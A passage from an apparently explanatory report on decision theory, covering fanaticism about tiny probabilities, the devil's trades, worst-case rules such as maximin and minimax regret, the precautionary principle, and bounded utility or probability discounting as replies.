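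Wilkinson favours a different method, which leaves out the best 1% and the worst 1% of the probability distribution, calculates the expected value of the rest, and takes the limit as the two cuts shrink towards zero. The Aquila game then has a value of zero, because its good and bad halves mirror each other. A version that compares options in pairs gives a ranking in all the cases above, including the extinction case. Making the two cuts equal is somewhat arbitrary, though Wilkinson replies that no other method values every symmetrical gamble at its midpoint. The rule also violates *independence*, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, should not change which is better.

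The more serious problem is fanaticism. If a vast good future is more likely than a vast bad one, then under Wilkinson's rule any increase in humanity's chance of long-term survival, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. The agent can rank its options again, but it would let 100 people die to raise that chance by 10⁻²⁰, or even by 10⁻²⁰⁰. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value theory has this result. In *Flummoxing expectations*, Wilkinson (2024) also finds that such extensions often give no ranking in other cases where the right one seems obvious.

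The alternative is a utility function that flattens out fast enough at very large gains and losses. The square root, which Wilkinson uses as an illustration, does not flatten quite fast enough for the Aquila game, because each tenfold increase in value still adds about the same amount to the sum. A cube root does, and a bounded function also works for any stranger games that the agent cannot rule out.

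### Always a better moment

Bounding utility does not help the trustee whose fund could always do more good next year. The philosopher John Pollock gave a simpler example in 1983, quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves forever, and the puzzle is when to drink it.

Suppose that the wine is worth n/(n + 1) after *n* years. Its value stays below 1 but rises every year, for example from 0.900 after nine years to 0.909 after ten. An owner who waits whenever waiting would make the wine more valuable never opens the bottle and gets nothing. The longer the owner plans to wait, the closer the plan's value comes to 1, but a plan to wait forever is worth 0. This sudden drop causes the problem, which therefore arises even though the wine's value is bounded.

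The problem disappears if waiting has a downside. If each year of waiting takes 10% off what the wine is worth to the owner, the best time to drink it is after three years. A risk of losing the prize can have the same effect. Suppose a company gains £1 million in value each year and has a 5% annual chance of collapse. In year 10, when it is worth £10 million, waiting another year means an expected loss of £500,000 for a gain of £1 million, so the owner should wait. By year 20 the expected loss has grown to £1 million, as much as the owner could gain, and the owner should sell. The online essay *An optimal stopping paradox* argues that an owner who waits at the start should wait for ever, because growth and risk are the same at every moment. This overlooks the increase in the amount at stake.

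Other cases have no such stopping point. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a man in Purgatory to whom God offers two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. At the end of that day, God offers him two more days in Heaven for another day in Hell, and he accepts for the same reason. He does this every day and so spends eternity in Hell, even though each deal would have left him better off if it had been the last.

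The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of case a "dynamic choice problem", in which each choice in a series seems to suit the agent's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. Arntzenius and colleagues reject the answer that the man's individual choices are rational but the overall pattern is not. They argue that people make particular decisions at particular times, so a rule about patterns gives him no reason to decide differently on any given evening. They look instead to *binding*, the ability to commit oneself in advance. A man who can bind himself to accept exactly 1,000 deals gets 1,000 days in Hell and 2,000 in Heaven. One more deal would always be better, so no number is best and he has to settle for one that is good enough. If he cannot bind himself, then on their view he may end up in Hell for ever without having made an irrational decision.

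The procrastination paradox comes from research on how an AI system could trust the systems it builds to replace it. In the paradox, a button needs to be pressed once, on any day. Each day's agent can press it or leave it to a successor that reasons the same way. Pressing takes a little effort, so an agent would rather not do it if another agent will. The first agent reasons that its successor also wants the button pressed, and so will either press it or first establish that a later agent will. The first agent trusts that reasoning, concludes that the button will be pressed whatever it does, and leaves it. Every successor reaches the same conclusion, so the button is never pressed.

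If a successor really were going to press the button, leaving it would be the right choice. Unlike the owner of the wine, these agents gain nothing more by further delay once they have saved the effort of pressing. They fail because they all falsely believe that a later agent will press it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that the proof of this belief has the form of an induction, in which each case rests on the next, but has no base case. A finite series has one, because the last agent has nobody to rely on. The first agent can also create one by handing on a counter that starts at 10 and drops by one each day, with the rule that whoever receives it at zero must press the button.

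A little doubt that anyone else will press the button would also help an agent to act. If pressing it gains 100 units and uses up one, an agent should press as soon as it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that nobody else ever will.

### Rules that look to the worst case

An agent that cannot assign probabilities might try a rule that does without them. *Maximin* tells it to look at the worst possible outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is best. *Minimax regret* uses a different measure. An option's regret in a given situation is the gap between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded there, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose a coastal town is deciding whether to build a sea wall, with these net benefits in millions of pounds:

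| Option | No flood | Flood | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 100 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Low wall | 80 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| High wall | 55 | 55 | 55 | 45 |

Maximin selects the high wall, which yields £25 million less than the low wall if there is no flood and only £5 million more if there is one. Minimax regret selects the low wall, whose largest regret is the £20 million the town would have saved by building nothing. This seems more sensible, but oddly, adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose the town could also build a seafront resort that would earn £200 million without a flood and lose £100 million with one. In millions of pounds, the largest regrets become 100 for no wall, 120 for the low wall, 145 for the high wall and 155 for the resort, so the rule now selects no wall.

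The best argument for focusing on the worst case starts from *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown probabilities. Suppose people can win £100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and another has 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they have to bet on red or on black. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because red and black cannot both have less than an even chance.

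In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that such preferences can follow from a coherent set of axioms. They kept transitivity and completeness but weakened independence, so that it applies only when the agent mixes both options with something whose outcome is certain. They also assumed *uncertainty aversion*, roughly that an agent indifferent between two uncertain bets never minds hedging by mixing them. An agent that satisfies these axioms acts as if it had a set of probability functions and judged each option by its lowest expected utility across the set. If the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, the agent values a bet on either colour there at only £30, against £50 for the first urn.

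If the town thinks the chance of a flood lies between 10% and 40%, the lowest expected benefits are 60 for no wall, 68 for the low wall and 55 for the high wall, so it should build the low wall. The axioms support this cautious use of the available evidence. They lead to plain maximin only in the extreme case where the town has no evidence and cannot exclude any probability from 0 to 1. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes this basis for caution from risk avoidance, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known.

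These rules stop being useful when catastrophe is possible under every option. Adding to the town's table an earthquake that would cost £1 billion whatever the town does makes all the worst outcomes equal, so maximin no longer favours any option. Minimax regret still selects the low wall, because the choice makes no difference in an earthquake and so causes no regret. But minimax regret also fails if each option has its own catastrophe. For example, a government that could cool the climate by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might disrupt the monsoon if it sprayed, and might let the ice sheets collapse if it didn't. If the two disasters are equally bad, the worst outcomes are equal and so are the largest regrets, so neither rule favours either option.

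A tie does not forbid any option, so the government could toss a coin. But if one disaster would be even slightly worse than the other, maximin requires the government to accept any loss smaller than the other disaster to avoid it, however improbable both are. The rule then produces something very like fanaticism about harms instead of paralysis.

### The precautionary principle

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts maximin and minimax regret as forms of precaution, the idea behind the precautionary principle in environmental law and policy. Weak versions hold only that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to refuse precautions against serious harm. Strong versions require regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely, and place the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

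The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing". Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a new heart drug. Approving it might harm the patients who take it. Refusing might cost the lives of patients it would have saved, and asking for another trial leaves them without it in the meantime. The regulator cannot prove that any of these options is safe, so a strong principle forbids all of them, as the ambulance driver's rule did. The principle appears to give guidance only to people who look at the risks on one side. Unlike the government deciding about the climate, this regulator cannot toss a coin, because every option breaks the rule.

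Sunstein's argument is correct about the strong version of the precautionary principle, which is not limited to threats of serious or irreversible damage. His *Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, makes clear that this version is his target. Defenders of precaution have mostly replied by adopting a narrower rule. Some don't treat the principle as a rule for choosing between policies. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) lists two other readings, as a requirement on how officials reach decisions and as a principle about what to believe. A requirement of the first kind, such as a duty to consult the public before licensing the drug, cannot forbid both licensing it and refusing it.

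The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's "core" precautionary principle of 2006 recommends maximin only under conditions that he takes largely from John Rawls. The agent must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains above the minimum that maximin would secure. The other options must be ones that could lead to outcomes the agent finds unacceptable. Gardiner adds that these outcomes must be realistic possibilities.

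Under these conditions, the town need not build the high wall. Maximin favours that wall because it secures £55 million, but the low wall has an acceptable worst outcome of £50 million and offers a possible extra £25 million that the town cares about, so Gardiner's principle doesn't apply. In the climate case, neither option has an acceptable worst outcome, so his principle recommends neither. Gardiner therefore avoids Sunstein's contradiction, but an agent whose every option could end in catastrophe still needs some other rule. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, denies that any single decision rule can capture precaution and looks instead to a variety of practices in navigation.

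The requirement that harms be realistic is important because without it, someone could always imagine a way for the precaution itself to end in disaster, much as Hiller and Hasan could always imagine another mugger who rewards Pascal for refusing. Hopster, who proposes a precautionary rule for climate decisions in which cost-benefit analysis fails, reports that scholars of the subject agree on this requirement, though on little else. But somebody has to decide which harms are realistic, and the rule is meant for cases in which nobody can say how probable the harms are.

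## The case for accepting fanaticism

A few philosophers accept fanaticism, even though it can mean letting 100 people die for a 10⁻²⁰ chance of a vast good. They argue that an agent that always refuses such gambles must make other choices that are even harder to defend.

### The devil's trades

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a person on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

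| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 0.990 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks excellent, because it multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99 and barely changes the risk. But after 50,000 trades the chance of getting any extra years is below 1 in 10²¹, so the person will almost certainly die that night. If they had stopped after ten trades, they would have had a 99% chance of living another ten billion years.

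If the last ticket is better than the first, fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call "recklessness", is true of years of life. If some trade is not worth making however large the devil makes the prize, the right attitude is timidity. The only other possibility is that every ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, so "better than" is not transitive.

This trilemma applies to any theory of how to rank prospects. Unless the theory is timid, it ranks each ticket below some slightly less likely ticket with a large enough prize. A finite number of slight reductions will take the chance of winning from 1 down to any probability above zero. By transitivity, the final ticket is then better than the sure thing.

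An agent that refuses one of the devil's offers is timid only if no larger prize would tempt it. Suppose an agent values 10ⁿ years at *n* + 1 units and death at zero. It stops after about 1,000 trades, because adding one more zero to the prize no longer makes up for the extra risk. But the devil can get it to trade again by adding two zeros at a time, and later three.

Beckstead and Thomas give another argument against timidity, which starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid agent might hold that no prize, however large, would make a 9.9% chance better. The first change to the raffle makes a win save 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This is surely an improvement, because a win almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Each further change adds a zero to the usual prize and takes one life from the unlucky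 one. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent that denies this is better than the original raffle must either deny that one of the 1,000 changes is an improvement or give up transitivity.

The philosopher Larry Temkin denies that "better than" is transitive. If he is right, both arguments fail. But if an agent prefers each ticket to the one before it and doesn't prefer the last to the first, it has trouble deciding which ticket it should keep.

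### Multiplying the stakes

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson grants that some people would rather turn down one of the devil's trades than accept fanaticism. He then argues that they must either let the scale of a choice reverse their ranking of the options or give enormous importance to minute differences in probability.

An agent with bounded utility can reverse its choice when the stakes are scaled up. The agent from the start of this report, which values *n* lives at n/(n + 1,000,000), can either save one life for sure or take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving a million. The sure option is worth about 0.000001 and the gamble 0.000005, so it gambles. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 100, the sure option is worth about 0.0001 and the gamble about 0.00001, so it takes the sure option. Wilkinson finds this reversal absurd, since the hundredth life matters as much as the first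 and the two choices have the same structure.

An agent can avoid such reversals by refusing every gamble whose chance of success is below some threshold, whatever the stakes. But if the threshold is one in a million, the agent would prefer saving one person with a probability just above it to saving 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below it, however small the difference between the two probabilities. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely, so in practice the agent often couldn't tell which option to choose under its own rule.

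The argument about scale is the less convincing of the two, because it assumes that only the ratios between the prizes should matter. An agent might also care about reaching some threshold, such as enough survivors to keep a town going, which 100 lives might meet and one life does not. The sharp line is harder to defend, because whatever makes a chance worth taking is unlikely to be present at one probability and absent at an almost identical one.

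Wilkinson also questions the intuition that fanaticism is absurd. In experiments, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In other studies, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people often treat small chances as zero, their horror at fanatical choices may come from the same mistake. That is a good reason to give the intuition less weight, but it isn't evidence that fanaticism is true. The same mistake would also make people poor judges of whether the devil's thousandth trade is a good one.

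### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson's other arguments concern events that an agent cannot affect. They adapt an old argument against the view that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, a prospective parent might need to study Egyptology, because the ancient Egyptians' happiness counts towards the average and could determine whether having a child would raise or lower it.

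The agent with bounded utility has the same problem if it counts all the good lives in history. Suppose it can save 100 lives for sure or take a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 100 million. If there were no good lives in ancient Egypt or anywhere else, it saves the 100, as before. If there were 99 million, its utility is already close to the upper bound, so 100 more lives add very little. Saving the 100 now adds about 0.00000001 to its utility, while the gamble adds an expected 0.00000005, so it gambles.

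Wilkinson's principle of *Background Independence* rules this out. It holds that adding the same known lives to every outcome should never change which option is better. An agent can obey it without being fanatical about goods. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) gives the example of an agent whose utility for *n* happy lives is −2⁻ⁿ. This function rises towards zero but never reaches it, so if the chance of winning is small enough, no prize can justify the gamble. Adding known lives multiplies all the utilities by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. Economists call this *constant absolute risk aversion*, meaning that the agent's attitude to a given gamble does not depend on how much it already has.

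But if *n* can be negative, because some lives are miserable, the same function falls without limit. This agent would choose ten miserable lives for certain over a 10⁻²⁰ chance of 100, so it is fanatical about harms, though not about goods. Russell proves more generally that an agent that obeys Background Independence must be fanatical about goods, harms or both, given stochastic dominance, some further assumptions about value, and a condition much like independence.

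Distant lives can also make a difference when the agent is uncertain about them. The following case adapts one from *Tiny probabilities of great value*. An agent on Earth can choose Safe, which creates one happy life, or Risky, which has a 10% chance of creating 11 and otherwise creates none. It cannot affect the planet Kepler-186f, some 500 light years away. If Risky would succeed, that planet has no inhabitants. If Risky would fail, it has between one and ten happy inhabitants, each number being equally likely. Here are the totals for the two planets together:

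| Total happy lives | Probability if the agent chooses Safe | Probability if it chooses Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Choosing Risky over Safe only moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 11. Risky therefore stochastically dominates Safe, and almost every decision theory requires the agent to choose it. The same construction works for smaller chances. If Risky has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success, we can suppose that the planet has anywhere from 1 to 10²⁰ inhabitants whenever Risky fails, and that the prize is 10²⁰ + 1 lives. An agent that would refuse this gamble if Kepler-186f did not exist must take it because the agent is uncertain about the planet's population.

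This version is weak because the planet is empty exactly when Risky succeeds, so Risky insures against a nearly empty universe, and wanting insurance isn't absurd. Wilkinson's own case removes the connection by making the distant events independent of the gamble. Their total value is extremely uncertain, with no upper or lower limit. Safe does better than Risky at reaching a given level of value when the distant total falls just short of it and one more life makes up the difference, whereas Risky does better when it succeeds and the distant total falls short by a lot. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, near misses are so rare that Risky dominates.

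For a choice between 100 lives and a 10⁻²⁰ chance, the spread must be about 10²² lives in Wilkinson's type of distribution. Ancient Egypt was far too small for that, so the agent would have to be uncertain about a vast number of inhabited planets. Wilkinson accepts that an agent may know enough about Egypt to avoid the problem, but thinks the agent's judgement should not depend on Egypt at all.

The Indology objection adds the possibility of research. Suppose the agent is uncertain about the Indus Valley civilisation, which archaeologists know less well than Egypt, but could learn exactly how good life there was with enough years of work. Whatever it learned, it would then face a known background, and by Background Independence it would no longer consider Risky better than Safe. Until it does the research, though, it has to choose Risky, even though it knows that any finding would make it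 abandon that ranking. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism, and if the case holds up, he seems right.

### What each person stands to gain

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* starts with a rescue involving only a few people. A volcano threatens two islands, with one person on the small island and four on the large one. There is only one boat, and it has time for only one trip. The captain is certain to reach the small island, but has a one in three chance of getting through the rough seas around the large one.

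Imagine first that the captain has lost the address book and knows the five names but not who lives where. Heading for the small island gives each person a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. Heading for the large island gives each person a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. The large island is better for everyone, so it is plausibly better overall. Finding the address book doesn't change how many people each trip would save in calm or stormy seas. The captain only learns who they are, which shouldn't matter, so the large island is still the better choice.

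The argument does not depend on these numbers. With *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one and a probability *p* of reaching the large one, sailing for the large island is better whenever *p* × *m* is greater than *n*. If the small island has 100 people and *p* is 10⁻²⁰, the captain should leave those 100 people to die once the large island has more than 10²² inhabitants.

Kowalczyk's argument should trouble people whose dislike of fanaticism comes from their willingness to ignore tiny chances in their own lives. Each islander only has to prefer a larger chance of survival to a smaller one, and none has to trade a likely good for an unlikely larger one. The argument also works for many agents with imprecise credences. If the committee's estimates of *p* range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹², a large enough population makes the large island better on every estimate, so the members agree.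 The argument fails only when the estimates come arbitrarily close to zero.

Christian Tarsney gives a more general argument, which he calls the argument from Anteriority, though he does not accept its conclusion. It has four premises:

- *Anteriority*: two options are equally good if every possible person has the same chance of each kind of life, and of never existing, under both.
- *Positive Additions*: adding enough people with good enough lives to a bad outcome can make it better than any given good outcome.
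- *Superdominance*: an option is better than another if all its possible outcomes are better than all the other's.
- *Transitivity*.

Take a good future and a bad one, and choose a group of happy people large enough that the bad future with that group added is better than the good future. Then consider two options, each with three equally likely states of the world:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
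|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | Bad future + group 1 | Bad future + group 2 | Bad future + group 3 |
| Gathered | Bad future + groups 1, 2 and 3 | Bad future | Bad future |

Every outcome of Spread is better than the good future, so by Superdominance, Spread is better than having the good future for certain. Moving from Spread to Gathered only changes when people exist. Everyone in the three groups has a one in three chance of a happy life under both options, so by Anteriority, the two are equally good. Gathered is therefore also better than having the good future for certain.

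With 10²⁰ groups and 10²⁰ states instead of three, Gathered gives a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an enormous happy population and otherwise leads to the bad future. By the same reasoning, Gathered is still better than getting the good future for certain. This conclusion is fanaticism, and it follows without any appeal to expected value.

### The same premises with infinitely many outcomes

These arguments use premises that seem safe, but several of them contradict one another when an option has infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney constructs a case in which Anteriority and Superdominance conflict. The version below uses whole numbers. State 1 has a probability of 1/2, state 2 of 1/4, state 3 of 1/8 and so on. Each group is twice as large as the one before. A happy life counts as +1 and a miserable one as −1.

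| People | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (1 person) | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group 2 (2 people) | none | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Group 3 (4 people) | none | none | +4 | −4 |
| Group 4 (8 people) | none | none | none | +8 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The pattern continues forever, and the total is always +1. Reversing every sign gives a second option, whose total is always −1. Superdominance implies that the first option is better. But under both options, the person in group 1 has a 1/2 chance of happiness and a 1/2 chance of misery, members of group 2 have a 1/4 chance of each, members of group 3 have a 1/8 chance of each, and so on. Since each person's chances are the same under both options, Anteriority implies that the options are equally good, which is a contradiction. Kowalczyk finds a similar contradiction for his own premises, using an infinite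 row of people in danger.

Russell shows that the arguments about distant events have the same problem. The natural principle behind them is *separability*, which says that what happens in places an agent cannot affect, even if uncertain, should not change how it ranks its options. Russell adapts a proof that Zachary Goodsell applied to population ethics. In the full St. Petersburg game, the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. In a reduced game, each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on). The full game is clearly better, so by separability, playing it both on Earth and in a distant galaxy must be better than playing the reduced game in both.

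But suppose the same flips decide both full games, and the reduced games use those flips plus one extra coin. If the extra coin lands heads, the reduced game on Earth pays 1 and the distant one pays twice the full prize minus 1. If it lands tails, the two payoffs swap. Each reduced game still pays 1 with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4 and so on. Yet however the coins land, the two reduced games together pay twice the full prize, the same as the two full games. The pair of full games is therefore no better than the reduced pair, so separability conflicts with stochastic dominance.

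The Indology objection is weaker still. It depends on the principle that one option cannot be better than another if, for some question, it would not be better whatever the answer. This principle is false if fanaticism is true. A fanatic considers the St. Petersburg game better than any of its possible prizes, which also exposes the fanatic to a money pump. If a second, independent game has the same odds but each prize is one life larger, it stochastically dominates the first and so is better. But whatever prize it gives will be finite, and so worse than playing the first game. An opponent of fanaticism can accept both stochastic dominance and the principle, but a fanatic cannot, so Wilkinson's accusation of irrationality applies to his own view.

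### Replies and remaining doubts

The obvious reply is to restrict the premises to options with finitely many outcomes, where the contradictions do not arise and the premises still imply fanaticism. This is fair up to a point, since many familiar rules fail for infinite quantities. Russell objects that the reasons for the premises do not depend on finiteness. If distant events are irrelevant because the agent cannot affect them, they should be irrelevant however many outcomes are possible. Once the general principle has failed, we should be less confident in the restricted one too. Anyone who relies on the Indology objection also cannot make this reply, because that objection needs a distant total with no lower limit, and so infinitely many outcomes. If there were a worst possible total, Risky would have some chance of leaving the universe at that level and Safe would have none, so Risky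 could not dominate.

A better restriction requires the distant events to be independent of the agent's options. Russell's games break that condition because they share coins. *Tiny probabilities of great value* explains that this weaker principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the Egyptology argument against Russell and Goodsell, arguing that its premises can be justified. Independence is less arbitrary than finiteness because it excludes cases where an option works as insurance, which is where distant events seemed most relevant. This makes the Egyptology argument stronger than the Indology one, though Wilkinson originally ranked the Indology argument higher.

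Kowalczyk replies differently to the infinite cases, suggesting that "better" is indeterminate in them, much as "larger" is for infinite collections. Galileo noticed that the square numbers can be paired one to one with all the whole numbers, although they are only some of them. Pairing the members of two collections and checking whether one contains all of the other and more are both good tests of size, but they agree only for finite collections. Mathematicians can use either test to extend the idea of size to infinite collections without doubting that five is more than three. Kowalczyk suggests that fanaticism is true on every acceptable way of extending "better" to infinite cases. This would explain why no premise has to be wrong in ordinary cases, but it assumes that every acceptable extension keeps the premises in finite cases, which opponents dispute.

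Tarsney disputes it for Anteriority. To apply that premise, one has to identify the same person in different possible worlds and compare their chances. He doubts that there is any fact, or at least any fact that matters morally, about which merely possible person in one world is the same as someone in another. Without such a fact, an agent can compare only the overall value of outcomes. This objection is persuasive for people who might never exist, but less so for Kowalczyk's islanders, who are already alive and whose names the captain has on a list. Someone who refuses to compare even the islanders' chances across worlds will struggle to explain what it means for a vaccine to reduce a particular child's risk of dying.

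Tarsney's other objection does not depend on this doubt about identity. It rests on a case in which a black hole will destroy the Earth in 50 years, and humanity can build one of two spacecraft to carry a few survivors to another star. Design 1 works only if one physical theory is true, and Design 2 only if a rival theory is. The theories are equally likely, but the first implies that the universe contains millions of other civilisations, and the second implies that humanity is probably alone. Every individual has the same chance under both designs, so Anteriority implies that the designs are equally good. Tarsney prefers Design 2, because it makes a universe without any civilisation much less likely, and thinks it would be reasonable to pay extra for it.

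If that preference is reasonable, an agent may care about how people's fates are connected as well as about each person's chances. The captain may then have a reason to save 100 people for certain, since on the riskier trip everyone will almost certainly die. But choosing the safer trip means telling all the islanders, before anyone knows who lives where, that it gives each of them a smaller chance of survival.

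None of this affects the devil's trades, which involve only one person and finitely many outcomes. Tarsney replies that an opponent of fanaticism can reject the intuition that a large enough prize always justifies a slight extra risk. This position is consistent, but the opponent still has to explain why, beyond some point, no number of extra years would be worth even a 0.1% reduction in the chance of getting them.

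## The case for limiting the weight of tiny probabilities

An opponent of fanaticism has to refuse one of the devil's trades, and the refusal looks arbitrary whichever trade it is. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) argues that this is a minor drawback of moderation, the paper's term for any view that rejects fanaticism.

### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett imagines a donor who can save 1,000 lives through an anti-malaria charity or pay for research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of creating 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has a million times the expected value of the charity, but most people would give to the charity. Barrett thinks this judgement becomes firmer on reflection, because fanaticism has other odd results besides ranking the St. Petersburg game above all its prizes. Given a few widely accepted assumptions, a fanatic must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to the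 certainty of any finite good. Nobody can be sure that infinite goods are impossible, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if every act were exactly as likely as its alternatives to bring one about. A consistent fanatic would therefore spend all their time looking for tiny differences between those chances.

So fanatics need strong arguments, and Barrett finds none. He sets aside the argument from distant events because fanatics cannot reconcile separability with stochastic dominance either. The remaining argument is the devil's trades, which he compares to removing grains from a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet three grains are not a heap. "Negligible" is vague in the same way. A moderate can agree that a large enough prize makes up for a slight loss of probability, unless the loss makes the probability negligible. No single trade seems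 to do that, so every trade looks attractive, even though one of them does make the probability negligible.

This explains why people like each trade and still find the final ticket absurd, but not when the person on their deathbed should stop trading. Somewhere between the tenth ticket and the fifty-thousandth, they have to refuse an offer that looks as good as the one before. However, people live with vague limits elsewhere. A parent may look away from a toddler for a second but not for ten minutes, and has to look back at some particular moment.

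### A ceiling on utility

Most decision theorists who want to avoid fanaticism do so with a bounded utility function. A simple one is

u(x) = 1 − e^(−x/k)

where *x* is a number of happy days, *e* is about 2.718 and *k* sets how quickly the function levels off. Utility is 0 at *x* = 0 and about 0.63 at *x* = *k*, and it approaches 1 without reaching it.

Suppose Pascal's *k* is 30,000 days, or about 82 years. His wallet is worth one happy day, which has a utility of about 0.00003. The mugger offers a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of 10¹⁸ days. Since no outcome has a utility above 1, the offer is worth at most 10⁻¹⁶. The wallet is worth more than 300 billion times as much, and promising more days would not raise the offer above that limit.

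Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the ceiling protects Pascal only if it is low enough compared with the value of his wallet. If his *k* were 10¹⁷ days, one day would have a utility of 10⁻¹⁷ and the offer would be worth about ten times as much, so he would pay. Disliking risk is not enough to protect him either. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious agent gives extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. It might, for example, square the probability of winning, turning Pascal's 10⁻¹⁶ into 10⁻³². But Beckstead and Thomas show that this agent is still fanatical if its utility is unbounded, because the mugger can always raise the prize to compensate.

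A ceiling also makes an agent extremely cautious once it is doing well. Suppose Pascal, with *k* at 30,000 days, is certain of 300,000 happy days (about 820 years), which gives him a utility of 0.99995. He would decline a gamble with a 99.99% chance of a trillion happy years and a 0.01% chance of nothing, because its utility is at most 0.9999. If he were certain of 3 million days, he would decline a gamble with even a 10⁻⁴³ chance of losing them, whatever the prize.

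We can limit how much a bad outcome counts by using the same curve upside down for days of misery, so that utility never falls below −1. Pascal then becomes extremely reckless when things are going badly. Suppose he faces 300,000 days (about 820 years) of misery, which has a utility of −0.99995. He can swap this for a gamble with a 0.01% chance of no misery at all and a 99.99% chance of a trillion years of it. The gamble's utility is about −0.9999, which is slightly higher, so he takes it.

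A ceiling on utility might mean that extra happy days become less valuable as they accumulate. Beckstead and Thomas doubt this, especially for bad outcomes, since the thousandth year of misery seems as bad as the first. Alternatively, every day might have the same value while the utility function expresses an attitude to risk. That is consistent, but the attitude has to be as extreme as in the examples above. Kosonen also shows that an agent who adds up people's well-being and then applies a bounded utility function to the total will sometimes choose an option that is worse for some people and better for no one.

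Barrett objects that a ceiling does not capture the intuition it is meant to protect. In one of his cases, the speculative research has a 90% chance of creating 10²⁷ lives, and the charity still saves 1,000. The research is clearly better, but an agent close enough to its ceiling might choose the charity, depending on the function. With the exponential function, measured in lives, the agent chooses the charity only if *k* is below about 434, which would be far too low for decisions about whole populations.

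His other case is harder to avoid. An agent is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that the agent is alone in it. One option adds 10⁶⁰ people if the world is populous, and the other adds one person if the agent is alone. With *k* at one million lives, utility in the populous world is already so close to its upper bound that the 10⁶⁰ people add only about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. The other option adds about 10⁻²⁴ in expectation, so the agent prefers a tiny chance of adding one person to near-certainty of adding 10⁶⁰. The gentler function n/(n + 1,000,000) gives the sensible answer here, but it too fails if the populous world has more than about 10³⁰ inhabitants.

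### Ignoring small probabilities

The other method leaves values unchanged and disregards probabilities that are too small. Nicolaus Bernoulli, who devised the St. Petersburg game, proposed it in 1714 in a letter to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort. The philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) revived it, and Monton named it *Nicolausian discounting*.

Supporters of limiting the weight of tiny probabilities have disagreed about how small is too small. Barrett lists thresholds of 1 in 10,000 (the naturalist Buffon, in 1777), 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet, in 1785) and 1 in two quadrillion (Monton). Buffon and Condorcet based theirs on everyday risks that people ignore. If an agent drops every St. Petersburg prize less likely than its threshold, it values the game at about 13 lives with Buffon's figure, 17 with Condorcet's and 50 with Monton's.

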